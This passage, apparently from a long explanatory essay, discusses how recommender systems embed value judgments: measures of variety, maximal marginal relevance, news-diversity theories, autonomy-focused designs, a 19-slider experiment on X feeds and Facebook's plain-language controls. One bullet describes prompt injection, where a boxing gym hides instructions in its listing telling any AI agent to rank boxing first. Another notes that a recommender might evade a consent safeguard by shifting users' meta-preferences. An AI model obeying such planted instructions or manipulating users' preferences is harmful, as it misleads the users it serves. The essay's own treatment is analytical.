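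Adding more activities doesn't help. With 200 of them, any pair shares 2¹⁹⁸ predicates, because each of the other 198 can either fit a predicate or not. The theorem is named for its implication that an ugly duckling resembles any other duckling as much as two ordinary ducklings resemble each other.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, connects the theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both depend on treating odd predicates as no worse than familiar ones. Blumson calls the conclusion that everything resembles everything else equally "absurd", and lists ways to avoid it, such as holding that only some predicates pick out real properties, or denying that resemblance depends on how many properties things share.

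In practice, engineers give the app a short list of features, such as "involves singing" and "costs less than £5", and leave out "is not the gospel choir". Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, argues that this involves a value judgment, at least for human activities, though that isn't obvious because anyone would find "is not the gospel choir" a silly basis for comparison. Biologists may have objective reasons to classify animals one way rather than another, but how we classify activities depends on our practical interests. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker observed that someone who can become a baseball pitcher or a poet has more freedom than someone who can become a pitcher or a shortstop, another position in baseball. Sorting careers by first letter would group the pitcher with the poet, but we don't sort them that way because the first letter of a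 job makes very little difference to anyone's life.

This is still a much weaker judgment than saying that poetry is better than baseball. Garnett points out that people who disagree bitterly about the value of options can still agree about how varied they are. Two people may agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between using a contraceptive and having an abortion, even if one thinks abortion is gravely wrong. The proposal to widen choice therefore partly succeeds. A curator can choose a varied set without deciding which options are best, but has to decide which differences matter in people's lives.

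Variety can also be justified without knowing what is best. Someone who believes that a blue car is the best way to travel may be wrong, and Garnett argues that a train is better insurance against that mistake than a red car. The same argument supports varying an app's suggestions when it is uncertain what the newcomer would enjoy. But which set gives the best insurance depends on which mistakes are likely. A choir, a gym, a quiz, a film club and a Portuguese class protect well against a wrong guess about taste, but they don't help if they all meet on Thursdays and the newcomer turns out to work then.

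### When the distances are known

Even if everyone agreed on how far apart the options were, variety would still be hard to measure. Van Hees considers options spaced evenly along a line, such as holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks but are otherwise identical. To choose which holiday to add to a set, a travel site must measure how far each candidate is from the whole set. Suppose it uses the distance to the nearest member, and follows the rule that a more distant option always adds more freedom, while equally distant options add the same amount.

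- Start with {1, 4}. Two weeks and three weeks are each one week from the nearest member, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {1, 3, 4}.
- Start with {3, 4}. One week is two weeks from the nearest member, and two weeks is only one week from it, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- It follows that {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- Now start with {2, 4}. One week and three weeks are equally distant from the nearest member, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts the previous line.

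No consistent ranking can follow this rule. Van Hees derives similar contradictions by combining other plausible axioms with a rule that uses the farthest member, or a weighted mixture of the nearest and farthest, instead of the nearest alone. The problem arises because such measures leave out the rest of the set.

Adding up the distances to every member avoids the contradiction but rewards near-duplicates. If a site already offers holidays of 7 and 21 days, a 14-day holiday is 7 days from each, for a total distance of 14. A 6-day holiday is 1 day from the first and 15 days from the second, for a total of 16. By this measure, the 6-day holiday adds more choice than the 14-day one, even though it is nearly the same as the 7-day holiday already on offer. Van Hees shows that averaging the distances has the same problem, and that a plausible axiom against rewarding tiny differences is inconsistent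 with the rule about adding more distant options.

Diversity can still be measured despite these results. They don't apply to the measure that gave the quiz 4 and the gospel choir 1, because it uses a weaker version of the third axiom. But a designer has to give up at least one principle that sounded reasonable, and can't work out which one from dictionaries and data about holidays. A retailer might accept some near-duplicates to cover the whole range, while an app with five places has no room for them.

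### Measuring freedom without evaluating options

Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) offers a way to avoid judgments of similarity altogether, by measuring freedom as a physical quantity. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, explains that Carter starts from a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner:

Freedom = F / (F + U)

F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing, and U is the number that somebody does prevent. People can describe one movement in countless ways, so Carter identifies actions with bodily movements. Carter then divides space and time into small units so that the number of movements is finite. An action also gets more weight if its foreseeable results take up more space and time. Being able to clap would therefore add more freedom for someone who could start an avalanche by clapping than for someone whose clap only made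 a noise.

Carter counts each result only once when measuring freedom. Firing a gun with the left hand or the right may send the same bullet along the same path, so the second option adds little. Carter uses this rule to explain why variety seems to matter. A choice of 21 brands of washing powder doesn't give people three times as much freedom as a choice of seven, because any of the brands would wash the same clothes. Likewise, a red car takes people to much the same places as a blue one. On this account, options we call similar usually have overlapping physical effects, so nobody has to judge whether the similarity matters.

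Cote gives examples in which the amount that options overlap doesn't match how similar they are. Twenty-six pizzerias scattered across a city occupy different buildings, so eating in one overlaps very little with eating in another, yet a street with one Thai, one Korean and one Peruvian restaurant offers more variety. Conversely, marking essays, watching a film and playing chess at a computer are very different activities, but they all involve sitting in the same chair and changing the same small region of the world. Garnett adds the example of two restaurants, one with fifty different wines and the other with fifty merlots. Drinking a bottle from either list has almost the same physical consequences, although the first list is far more varied.

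Matthew Kramer found that Carter's formula doesn't remove double counting as Carter had intended. According to Garnett, Carter measures combinations of actions that a person can perform together, so washing clothes counts once in a combination that includes buying Persil and again in one that includes buying Daz. Carter conceded that the formula was probably at fault. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (2004), Carter also argues that economists confuse freedom with freedom of choice, and that a person can gain one without gaining the other. That would help explain why a second car can seem to add something to a person's freedom but little to their choice.

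Robert Sugden raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone measuring freedom should adopt the perspective of physics rather than that of a biologist or an artist. Carter answers that choosing a physical measure does rest on values, such as autonomy and progress, but that the measure itself doesn't favour one ethical view over its rivals. Garnett thinks Carter is broadly right, because the reasons for valuing freedom can also help decide how to measure it. Even so, Carter's defence starts from an argument about why freedom is worth having.

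A more basic problem with using the measure to guide curation is that, by this measure, the newcomer is equally free whether the app shows them five varied activities or five choirs. Cote reports that Carter counts only physical prevention as making someone unfree, and the app prevents nobody from doing anything. If a designer applied the measure to the presented set instead, a quiz, a film club and a Portuguese class that met in the same upstairs room might count as less varied than three choirs on opposite sides of the city.

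Garnett ends with a compromise in which a state that wants to be reasonably neutral considers the value of particular freedoms and both the variety and number of people's options. Garnett includes number because judgments of variety aren't fully neutral. That may be good advice for a government that can create or remove options. But if an app always shows five activities, the number is fixed, so only variety and value can help select them.

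### Variety in a ranking formula

Engineers often build variety into a list at the re-ranking stage with a method called *maximal marginal relevance*, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results and summaries. The software picks items one at a time. At each step it takes the item with the highest score, where

Score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any item already chosen

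Relevance is the system's estimate of how well an item suits the user or the query. The designer sets λ, the weight of relevance against variety, between 0 and 1. At 1, variety has no effect on the selection, and at 0, relevance affects only the choice of the first item.

Suppose the newcomer's film club uses this method to suggest what to show. Film A is a 1950s western with a relevance of 0.9, film B is a recent western with 0.8, and film C is a 1950s musical with 0.7. With λ at 0.5, the software chooses A first because it is the most relevant. The second choice depends on what makes films similar. If only genre counts, A and B have a similarity of 1, and A and C have a similarity of 0. If only period counts, the figures swap.

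| Candidate for second place | Similarity by genre | Similarity by period |
|---|---|---|
| B, recent western | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0 = **0.40** |
| C, 1950s musical | 0.35 − 0 = **0.35** | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |

The musical comes second if similarity is measured by genre, and the recent western comes second if it is measured by period. The films, the predictions and the weight on variety are the same in both cases. A designer could use both features, but would then have to decide how much each matters. In this example, the musical comes second only if genre makes up more than 55% of the similarity score.

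Choosing λ also involves a judgment about how much relevance to give up for variety. With similarity measured by genre, the recent western returns to second place once λ rises above about 0.91.

Engineers may prefer to learn similarity from data, for instance by treating two films as similar if the same people watch both, so that they don't have to choose between genre and period by hand. But two films can share an audience because they suit the same mood, because they have the same star or because a streaming service promoted them together. A list varied by this measure contains films that tend to attract different people, which may not be the kind of variety a film club wants.

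### Diversity in the news

A poor measure of variety matters more in news than in a film club because it affects what citizens know about one another, so media scholars have thought harder about what diversity is for. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) met to discuss news recommenders and concluded that there is no single gold standard for measuring diversity. News can vary in its topics, viewpoints, language and style, and in the people who appear in it. Which kinds matter depends on the publisher's mission and the theory of democracy behind it.

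Helberger described four such theories in 2019, and Vrijenhoek and co-authors turned them into measures for recommender systems in 2021. On a *liberal* theory, citizens pursue their own interests, so a good recommender matches each reader's tastes, and it doesn't matter much if different readers see different stories. On a *participatory* theory, people should have the shared information they need to take part in politics, and viewpoints should appear roughly in proportion to their support in society. On a *deliberative* theory, debate should be calm and competing views should get an equal hearing. On a *critical* theory, the news should challenge those in power, so a good recommender favours marginalised voices and accepts more emotional language.

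These theories can lead to different judgments of the same news feed. Suppose that out of every 12 residents of a city, nine want to keep parking charges, two want to abolish them and one wants to ban cars altogether. A newspaper has room for 12 opinion articles. A participatory editor might publish nine, two and one, while a deliberative editor might publish four of each. A critical editor might give most of the space to the smallest group, especially if the press normally ignores it. A liberal editor could send each reader whichever articles interested them. All four could say they valued diversity without deciding whether parking charges were a good idea, but they would be relying on different views of what citizens owe one another.

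Bernstein and colleagues warn that maximising an arbitrary measure of diversity can fragment and polarise the news. For example, a system that rewards distance between viewpoints might select the most extreme article on each side, as might a system using one of the measures that count only the two most dissimilar options.

An experiment with Danish news data shows how much the choice of target matters. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to move recommendations towards a chosen mix of categories without retraining the model. The method divides each category's target share by the share the model currently gives it, then multiplies the model's scores for articles in that category by the result. If crime stories make up 20% of the recommendations and the target is 10%, the system halves the score of every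 crime story and then rescales all the scores.

The researchers tested two targets on data from the newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. The *editorial* target copied the mix of categories in editors' lists of candidate articles. The *uniform* target gave every category an equal share. Moving towards the editorial target made the system slightly better at predicting which articles people clicked, while moving towards the uniform target generally made it worse. The data came from past clicks, not live tests, and readers could click only on articles the newspaper had offered them, which may have favoured the editorial target.

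Giving categories equal space also reduced the number of different articles shown across all readers. Each reader got ten articles from a pool of 155. Before the adjustment, 88.4% of the pool (about 137 articles) appeared in at least one reader's list. When Kruse and colleagues applied their method almost fully and always picked the highest-scoring articles, that share fell to 73.5% (about 114) under the uniform target and rose to 91.6% (about 142) under the editorial one. Small categories contain few articles, so giving them more space presumably meant showing the same few articles to many people.

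The uniform target depends on how the newspaper divides up its articles, although it may look like the target that involves less judgment. Three of the nine categories in the results (consumption, income and private finance) are about money, so equal shares would give money a third of the recommendations and everything filed under "news" a ninth. If the newspaper merged the three money categories, money's share would fall to a seventh.

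## Do recommenders designed to protect autonomy avoid judging for the user?

An editor who sets a target for each category of news still decides what readers see. Some philosophers and computer scientists want readers to make more of that decision themselves, to protect *autonomy*, which means leading one's life substantially on one's own terms. Autonomy requires certain abilities, independence from other people's control and, on many accounts, suitable options. If the newcomer tells the app how to choose among its 200 activities, the five suggestions seem to reflect the newcomer's values, and the company seems not to need its own opinion of the activities.

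### Autonomy as a score

*Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) says that engineers had mathematical definitions of fairness and privacy but none of autonomy. Varshney starts from medical ethics, where most theories of autonomy require both liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity to act intentionally). Varshney argues that recommender systems reduce liberty by steering people, and often reduce agency because people usually have to accept the recommender or do without the service.

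To measure autonomy, Varshney uses self-determination theory, which holds that people thrive when they satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and a sense of connection to others. Psychologists working on the theory have developed a questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It measures how well people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how easily others can pressure them.

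The index describes a person, but its average over many users can be used to test a technology, and researchers have already used it this way with products for older people. The developers of the newcomer's app could randomly give each user one of two versions and keep the version whose users scored higher after a year. A few suggestions for Thursday evenings may do little to change a stable personality trait, so the test might need a great many users. Varshney's paper proposes this approach but does not test it.

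A designer can use the index to check an app without taking a view about choirs. But Varshney also wants designers to use such measures when they build recommenders, for example by training them on human feedback. Suppose people who take up boxing score higher after a year than people who join the choir, perhaps because a choir has a conductor who makes most of the decisions. A system trained to raise the score would recommend boxing, because it does more for one part of well-being as self-determination theory defines it. A newcomer who likes having a conductor might reject that theory. Varshney notes that medical ethics doesn't rank autonomy above its other principles, whereas self-determination theory treats it as the most important need, so a designer who uses the index to build a recommender also adopts a view about how much autonomy matters.

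Del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, use a *procedural* account, on which the autonomy of a choice depends on how the person came to make it, not on what they chose. A monk who has thought hard about his vows can therefore be as autonomous as a painter. They focus on competence (roughly, whether people are able to make a decision) and authenticity (roughly, whether the desires behind it are their own). They arrange their conclusions in a value hierarchy, which runs from an abstract value down to specific design features, and apply it to an imaginary recommender.

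A procedural account suits a company that doesn't want to rank activities, but the account's requirements still have to be specific. To choose the boxing gym competently, the newcomer presumably needs to know the price and the joining fee. They may also need to know how often beginners get hurt, or that half of them quit within a month. An app can't list every fact about every activity, so someone has to decide which facts a competent person would want. Many of these facts, such as prices and opening hours, are useful to almost anyone, and choosing to include them involves a much weaker judgment than choosing between boxing and singing.

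### Wanting to want something else

People's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) don't always match what they enjoy. The table shows the four possible combinations, with examples the newcomer might give.

| | Enjoys it | Doesn't enjoy it |
|---|---|---|
| Glad about that | Singing | Gambling |
| Wishes it were otherwise | Watching videos at 2 a.m. | Exercise |

A record of what people watch doesn't show which of their preferences they want to have. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, therefore argue that recommenders should also learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences.

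They add that what people want to like in future can differ from what they regret liking now. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, whereas someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. They also point out that people care how their tastes change. The author who dislikes mushrooms might happily learn to like them by trying recipes, but still object to a supermarket causing the same change for its own purposes.

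Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effect on someone's preferences should ask for consent first. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. For example, if it has inferred that someone likes 1970s musicals, that person could confirm this or mark the musicals they watched as an anomaly.

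Ashton and Franklin's proposal improves on some purely technical remedies. One earlier proposal penalised a recommender for shifting people's preferences "unnaturally", and counted a shift as natural if a random list of recommendations would have produced it. An app could then be penalised for helping the newcomer discover a love of singing that a random list wouldn't have produced. Under Ashton and Franklin's proposal, the newcomer could say that the change was welcome.

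They concede that a recommender might get around the safeguard by also changing people's meta-preferences. They think this would be harder, because meta-preferences are more stable. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. They say further research is needed on how easily a recommender could shift such wishes.

Designers who ask for users' consent must also decide when to ask. A feed can't pause before each of several hundred posts to predict how it might affect the user. If the feed asks before showing a run of dieting videos but not before a run of cookery videos, its designers have judged that the changes dieting videos might cause are more worrying. Film classification boards make the same sort of judgment when they warn parents about violence and sex but not about sentimentality.

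### Control can get in the way of self-knowledge

Brown, who showed how little a watched video reveals about what someone wants, bases a proposal on authenticity. Authentic people act on the desires they endorse and know themselves well enough to tell which those are. To help users act on the desires they endorse, Brown suggests surveys, recommenders that users can talk to, and "middleware", meaning outside services that would rank a platform's posts by rules the user picks.

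The two parts of authenticity can conflict. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". If both services had played only what she requested, she probably wouldn't have come across any of it. Brown proposes that the recommender tell users whom they resemble. It might tell someone that they often watch things popular with LGBTQ+ viewers, and ask whether they would like more.

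Such statements have to be accurate, because people draw conclusions from them. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, so she limits contact with her conservative relatives. In fact, the system chose the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. An explanation that mentioned "users like you" without specifying how they were like her would have made things worse.

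Explanations are therefore valuable, but a modern recommender may draw on thousands of signals, and nobody would read a list of them all, so each explanation has to select among them. Suppose House's viewing resembled that of lesbian viewers, people who like slow dramas and people who watch television late at night. All three comparisons would be true, but only the first would have told her much about herself. A designer who wants explanations to help people understand themselves has to decide which similarities are worth pointing out. Brown says people need self-knowledge to form desires that will lead to a happy life, which implies that a similarity is worth mentioning partly because it bears on how well someone's life will go.

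### A recommender that takes instructions

In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) make a more radical proposal, to replace ranking by clicks with a language model that chooses what people see based on goals they describe in ordinary words. The newcomer might write, "I'd like to make friends, I have a bad knee, and I don't want every evening to involve drinking." The model would compare descriptions of the activities with that statement. If it suggested a salsa class, the newcomer could ask why, see that it had not taken the knee into account, and correct it.

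In Lazar and colleagues' design, the system keeps a profile that the user can read and edit, and a record of what it has already shown them. It then finds and ranks candidates. In the simpler version, a language model scores items within an ordinary recommender. In the more ambitious version, the model acts as an agent that searches the web, so it could find a choir through a church's website even if no ticketing site listed the choir.

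Lazar and colleagues are interested in autonomy as control over one's own attention. They argue that current feeds weaken this control by responding to users' quick, automatic reactions, and that users can correct a feed only by blunt means, such as muting keywords or changing what they watch over a long period. They don't want to abolish ranking, because a chronological feed leaves people to do all the sorting, which demands too much of their attention.

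They identify four technical hurdles:

- **Finding candidates.** A language model can't read the whole internet every morning, so something has to narrow the choice first. The easiest solution is one central index, which could give its owner much of the power that platforms have now. Lazar and colleagues suggest that small local models could draw up a rough shortlist for a stronger model to rank.
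- **Computing cost.** Language models used more computing power than recommenders that engineers had refined for two decades, though the cost was falling quickly.
- **Modelling preferences.** Language models hadn't yet shown that they could keep a stable picture of one person's preferences over a long period. In one study, profiles written in ordinary language did about as well as a standard method that infers tastes from patterns in ratings.
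- **Prompt injection.** Someone can hide instructions in a web page for an AI agent to follow. A boxing gym could add a line to its listing telling any agent that reads it to put boxing first.

Lazar and colleagues think none of these technical problems is prohibitive, but they are less confident that people will want the extra work. They write that "there is no easy solution" except to design interfaces that ask for input sparingly.

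Even if engineers overcame all four, the system would do more than carry out instructions, because its profile contains "relevant societal values" as well as the user's preferences. Lazar and colleagues welcome the chance to nudge people in line with values and to limit collective risks, with good reason, since a feed that suits each reader can still be bad for a democracy. But someone other than the newcomer has to decide which societal values are relevant and what happens when they conflict with the newcomer's instructions.

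### Nineteen sliders

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes one of the few tested designs, which let people rank their own X feeds by the values expressed in the posts. The design used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite values tend to conflict.

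A language model, GPT-4o, gave every post a score from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. The user then gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, using a slider that moved in steps of 0.25. The system ranked posts by a weighted sum, as a platform's value model does:

Score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose someone sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and wealth to −1, and leaves the other sliders at zero.

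| Post | Caring | Tradition | Wealth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection for a sick neighbour | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Grandmother's festival recipe | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Photographs of a lavish charity ball | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

The collection comes first. If the user moves the tradition slider up one step, to 0.75, the recipe scores 6.5 and overtakes it.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers took about 270 posts at a time from each person's feed and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. Participants saw the top twenty posts from this ranking beside the top twenty from X's ranking, without labels, and chose which list contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but no better than chance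 (47.1%) for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

In the second experiment, 250 people could adjust up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders, depending on their group. They then tried to tell the feed ranked by their own settings from the one ranked by X. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall. The rate was 72.6% among those who had moved just one slider and 61.5% among those who had moved more than one. Moving more sliders than that made little further difference.

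So people who had set several values failed to recognise the result in nearly four trials out of ten, compared with five out of ten if they had guessed. Each slider worked as the formula specified, but it gives users only modest control if they often can't see its effect. Some participants who could use all 19 sliders complained that there were too many, while some who were limited to fewer wanted more.

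The finding that such feeds are uncorrelated with X's own order comes from the 47 people who had all 19 sliders. The researchers compared the orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.06, which means that, ignoring ties, the two feeds put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time.

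The researchers take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. A tau near zero isn't enough to show that, since a randomly shuffled feed would also have one. There is better evidence that the settings meant something to participants, whose slider positions were moderately correlated with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). But recognising a feed as their own doesn't mean participants would want to read it, since the ranking ignored how interesting the topic was to the reader and whether the author was a friend. Participants also used it for only one session, and the researchers say a longer study would be needed to find out whether people would choose such a feed over X's.

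### Facebook takes requests

Large platforms have begun to offer something similar. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook expanded its "Your Algorithm" feature in October 2026. Users can see topics Facebook has inferred they like, add or remove some, and tell a chatbot in their own words what they want. When they mark a post as interesting or not, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos, and the company says recommendations change immediately.

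Such a feature lets people correct some of the mistakes that recommenders make when they infer preferences from behaviour. Someone who keeps stopping at videos that irritate them can now say so. How much difference this makes depends on the rest of the system. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a small model first narrows the stock to roughly 10 to 100 reels, and other processes reduce the spread of problematic ones, before the main models predict what the user will find valuable. Postoria's guide for advertisers, *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), says that stated wishes are added to signals such as viewing time and don't replace them, and that Meta's announcement gave no formula for how much the wishes count. When Instagram introduced its earlier version, Social Media Today wrote that it might give people "at least the illusion" of influence.

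Users can check some controls more easily than others. Meta's *User Control* page describes a Facebook tab that shows updates from friends, where a stranger's post would be an obvious error. A user who asks for "more uplifting videos" and gets a video of a man rescuing a dog, followed by an advertisement for a meditation course, would find it much harder to tell whether the system did as they asked.

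### Who uses the controls, and how well do they choose?

Lazar and colleagues report that usually only a small minority of people adopt such controls. Brown quotes Stray and colleagues' finding that many users "simply don't see the value in engaging with them". Brown adds that this finding applies to existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts like this one, and may not hold for a recommender that people can talk to.

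Other studies suggest that people will use a control when it is easy to find and deals with something that bothers them. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's chronological feed, which takes one tap to select. Most people in the phone-limit experiment used the limits, but they had joined a study and received the offer directly, so the result may not apply to a setting buried in a menu.

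Giving users a control does not ensure that they can use it well. Resnick and Varian imagined in 1997 that shops and recommender systems would be separate businesses, and that customers would use whichever recommender suited them. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether people could make that choice sensibly.

The experiment used lotteries instead of products because a lottery's value to a particular person is easier to calculate. It measured how much risk each of 284 people was willing to take, then had them choose from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ordered the lotteries by their value to that person. The other also took into account the cost to an imaginary platform, so it favoured lotteries that the person would like but that paid out less on average. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds and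 knew them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

People chose the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the algorithm that served them and 21.3% with the platform's. The platform's algorithm cost them about $0.70 in expected winnings per choice. Each person then received a dollar and could spend some of it to change their chances of getting each algorithm for the last ten rounds. The chances started at 50% each, and every percentage point cost two cents. On average, people spent 14 cents in favour of the better algorithm, which raised their chance of getting it to 57%. The amount they spent was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from the better algorithm.

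Schleef concludes that a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Only one of the last ten rounds could count towards a participant's payment, so the better algorithm was worth less than it cost, and anyone who cared only about money should have spent nothing. Participants' spending wasn't related to their gains, but that would also have been true if they had all worked this out and spent nothing. However, they spent quite different amounts, and nothing Schleef measured explained much of the difference, which suggests confusion. They also had little information beyond twenty rounds of experience, and a label such as "this list favours cheaper prizes" might have helped a great deal.

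Schleef also had to define which algorithm was better, and did so by calculating each lottery's value from a standard formula and a single answer about risk. A participant who paid to keep the platform's algorithm may have made a mistake, or may have had tastes that the formula missed. The formula is fairly uncontroversial when the prizes are cash. But a regulator assessing whether newcomers had chosen the right recommender for how they spend their evenings would need some view of which evenings were good for them.

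### Someone has to write the menu

These designs give users real influence, but they don't remove the designer's judgment, because somebody chose which controls to offer, what to call them and how to arrange them.

With 19 sliders and nine positions for each, the X experiment offered more than a billion billion combinations, but none of them would bring up more jokes, more local news or fewer posts from people the user had never met. The researchers picked Schwartz's values because they cover a wide range, psychologists have studied them thoroughly and 19 sliders fit on a screen. They say that other value systems could replace them, and that even a comprehensive one may leave out values that matter to a particular culture.

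They also changed some of the names to make them easier to understand. "Dominance" became "Power" and "hedonism" became "Pleasure". The panel replaced "Self-Enhancement", Schwartz's heading for achievement, power, wealth and reputation, with "Personal Growth", which a user might well feel better about turning up.

The scoring rule contains further decisions. A post scores zero for tradition whether it is unrelated to tradition or attacks it. Someone who turns the tradition slider all the way up will therefore see attacks on tradition ranked level with unrelated posts, as long as the posts express none of the other values they have weighted. A scale with negative scores would have ranked the attacks lower.

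Designers also choose the settings that apply before a user changes anything. In the X experiment, the sliders had a default weight of zero. With every slider at zero, all posts would score zero, and the system broke ties by keeping X's order. The default was therefore the engagement feed that the sliders were meant to offer an alternative to, although no participant ended up with it because each had to move at least one slider. Moving only one slider still leaves much of X's order in place. Each post's score for one value is a whole number from 0 to 6, so at least 39 of the 270 posts must share a score, and those posts stay in X's order. All 270 posts also came from X's algorithmic feed.

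The newcomer's app would have similar gaps. It might have sliders for price, distance, company and physical effort. A newcomer who wanted somewhere to pray, or an evening of silence among other people, could set all four and get nothing suitable.

The main attraction of Lazar and colleagues' proposal is that people can type what they want instead of adjusting a fixed list of sliders. But a person or a model then has to interpret the words. If the newcomer asks for "something worthwhile", the system could suggest the food bank, the Portuguese class or the choir, depending on what it counts as worthwhile. It could ask the newcomer to explain, and often it should, but it would still have to decide which question to ask. The newcomer may also have used a vague word because they hadn't worked out what they wanted.

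### When people don't do what they said

A newcomer might tell the app that they want to make friends and are tired of pubs, and then open the page for the pub quiz every evening. The system has to combine the two kinds of evidence. One simple way is

Score = w × fit with stated wishes + (1 − w) × fit with behaviour

Here w is the weight on what the newcomer said.

| | Fit with wishes | Fit with behaviour | Score if w = 0.8 | Score if w = 0.4 |
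|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.78** | 0.54 |
| Pub quiz | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | **0.56** |

The order changes when w is about 0.42. A designer who sets a high w treats the visits to the quiz page as lapses, and one who sets a low w treats the request as a good intention the newcomer doesn't really hold. The newcomer may be drawn to the quiz against their better judgment, or may have said they were tired of pubs because it sounded like the right thing to say.

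The designer also has to decide how long a request should last. If the app starts with w at 0.8 and halves it every week, the choir will rank first for the first few days, and the quiz will return to first place within a week. If the request never expires, the app could still be recommending choirs two years later, after the newcomer has made plenty of friends and lost interest in singing.

An app could let users decide this too by asking, "When your clicks and your instructions disagree, which should we follow?" Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences would be useful here, since they are preferences about this kind of conflict. But the designer would still have to choose a default for people who skip the question, and a rule for people who choose "my instructions" and then keep overriding them. Ashton and Franklin note that there can be any number of levels of meta-preference, so in practice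 the designer also has to decide where to stop asking.

The designer's judgment may matter less at each successive level. Many people want their feed to follow their wishes on some subjects, but far fewer have firm, differing views about how a system should settle conflicts among those wishes. A sensible default at the third level would probably bother almost nobody. The objection shows that the designer's judgment never disappears entirely, but its influence could still become very small.

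Some designers also want to limit what users can choose. The researchers behind the sliders worry that people will shut out every value they don't share, so they suggest that a platform could stop users from raising or lowering a value beyond a certain point relative to the rest of the population. That might be good for public debate, but somebody would have to decide how much or how little weight a person may give to tradition or equality.

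### A thinner kind of judgment

Defenders of these designs can accept this and still argue that choosing controls is much less presumptuous than choosing content. A panel with one slider for tradition and another for pleasure doesn't rank one above the other, and a monk and a nightclub owner could both use it. The designer has judged only that many people care about these things, much as a curator who aims for variety judges only which differences matter.

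The judgment is also easier to see and challenge. Anyone can read a list of 19 values and complain that humour is missing, but a newcomer who gets five suggestions can't complain that they left out a choir the newcomer has never heard of. Users who dislike the effect of a slider can move it back themselves, while those who dislike the weight that X gives to replies have to persuade the company to change it.

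The reply works very well for the list of controls and for the people who use them, but less well for defaults. The default feed has to put something first, so choosing a default is a judgment about content, and the choice matters more the fewer people change it. If one user in twenty adjusts the settings, the company still decides the order for the other nineteen. A company could make people choose before it shows them anything, but many would pick whichever option came first or was easiest to understand, just to get past the question.

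Some of the judgments are also hidden. People can see the name on a slider, but they can't see how a language model scored a post or how much weight Facebook gives to their requests. Publishing those rules would remove much of the objection. Middleware would also help by letting users who disliked one company's panel switch to another's without leaving the platform. Schleef's experiment leaves some doubt, though, about how well they would choose.

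Users may also not want the control. The newcomer asked for ideas partly because they didn't want to work through 200 activities, and they might not want to adjust 19 sliders either. This is consistent with a procedural account of autonomy, because people can freely decide to leave a choice to someone else, as they do when they ask a waiter what is good. A panel that respected this decision would need an option to let the system choose, and the company would have to decide how it does so.

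## What does an AI assistant judge when it offers a short list?

A newcomer who doesn't want to adjust sliders might instead ask an AI assistant, "I've just moved here. What could I do on Thursday evenings?" The assistant suggests the choir, the pub quiz and the Portuguese class, and says it would start with the choir because singing with others is an easy way to make friends.

The assistant's reply stops at three activities, so the newcomer has to ask for more instead of scrolling. The assistant also gives reasons for its list without being asked, including a claim about what is good for people who have just moved. When the app sorted activities by attendance, a critic had to work out how the company might defend the list.

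An AI assistant has no explicit formula for choosing which options to list. X published the weight its recommender gives to a predicted reply, but no engineer set how much an assistant should weigh friendship against the price of a ticket. If the model has such weights, they came from training and are spread across the model, so researchers have to infer them from what it picks.

### From the request to a favourite

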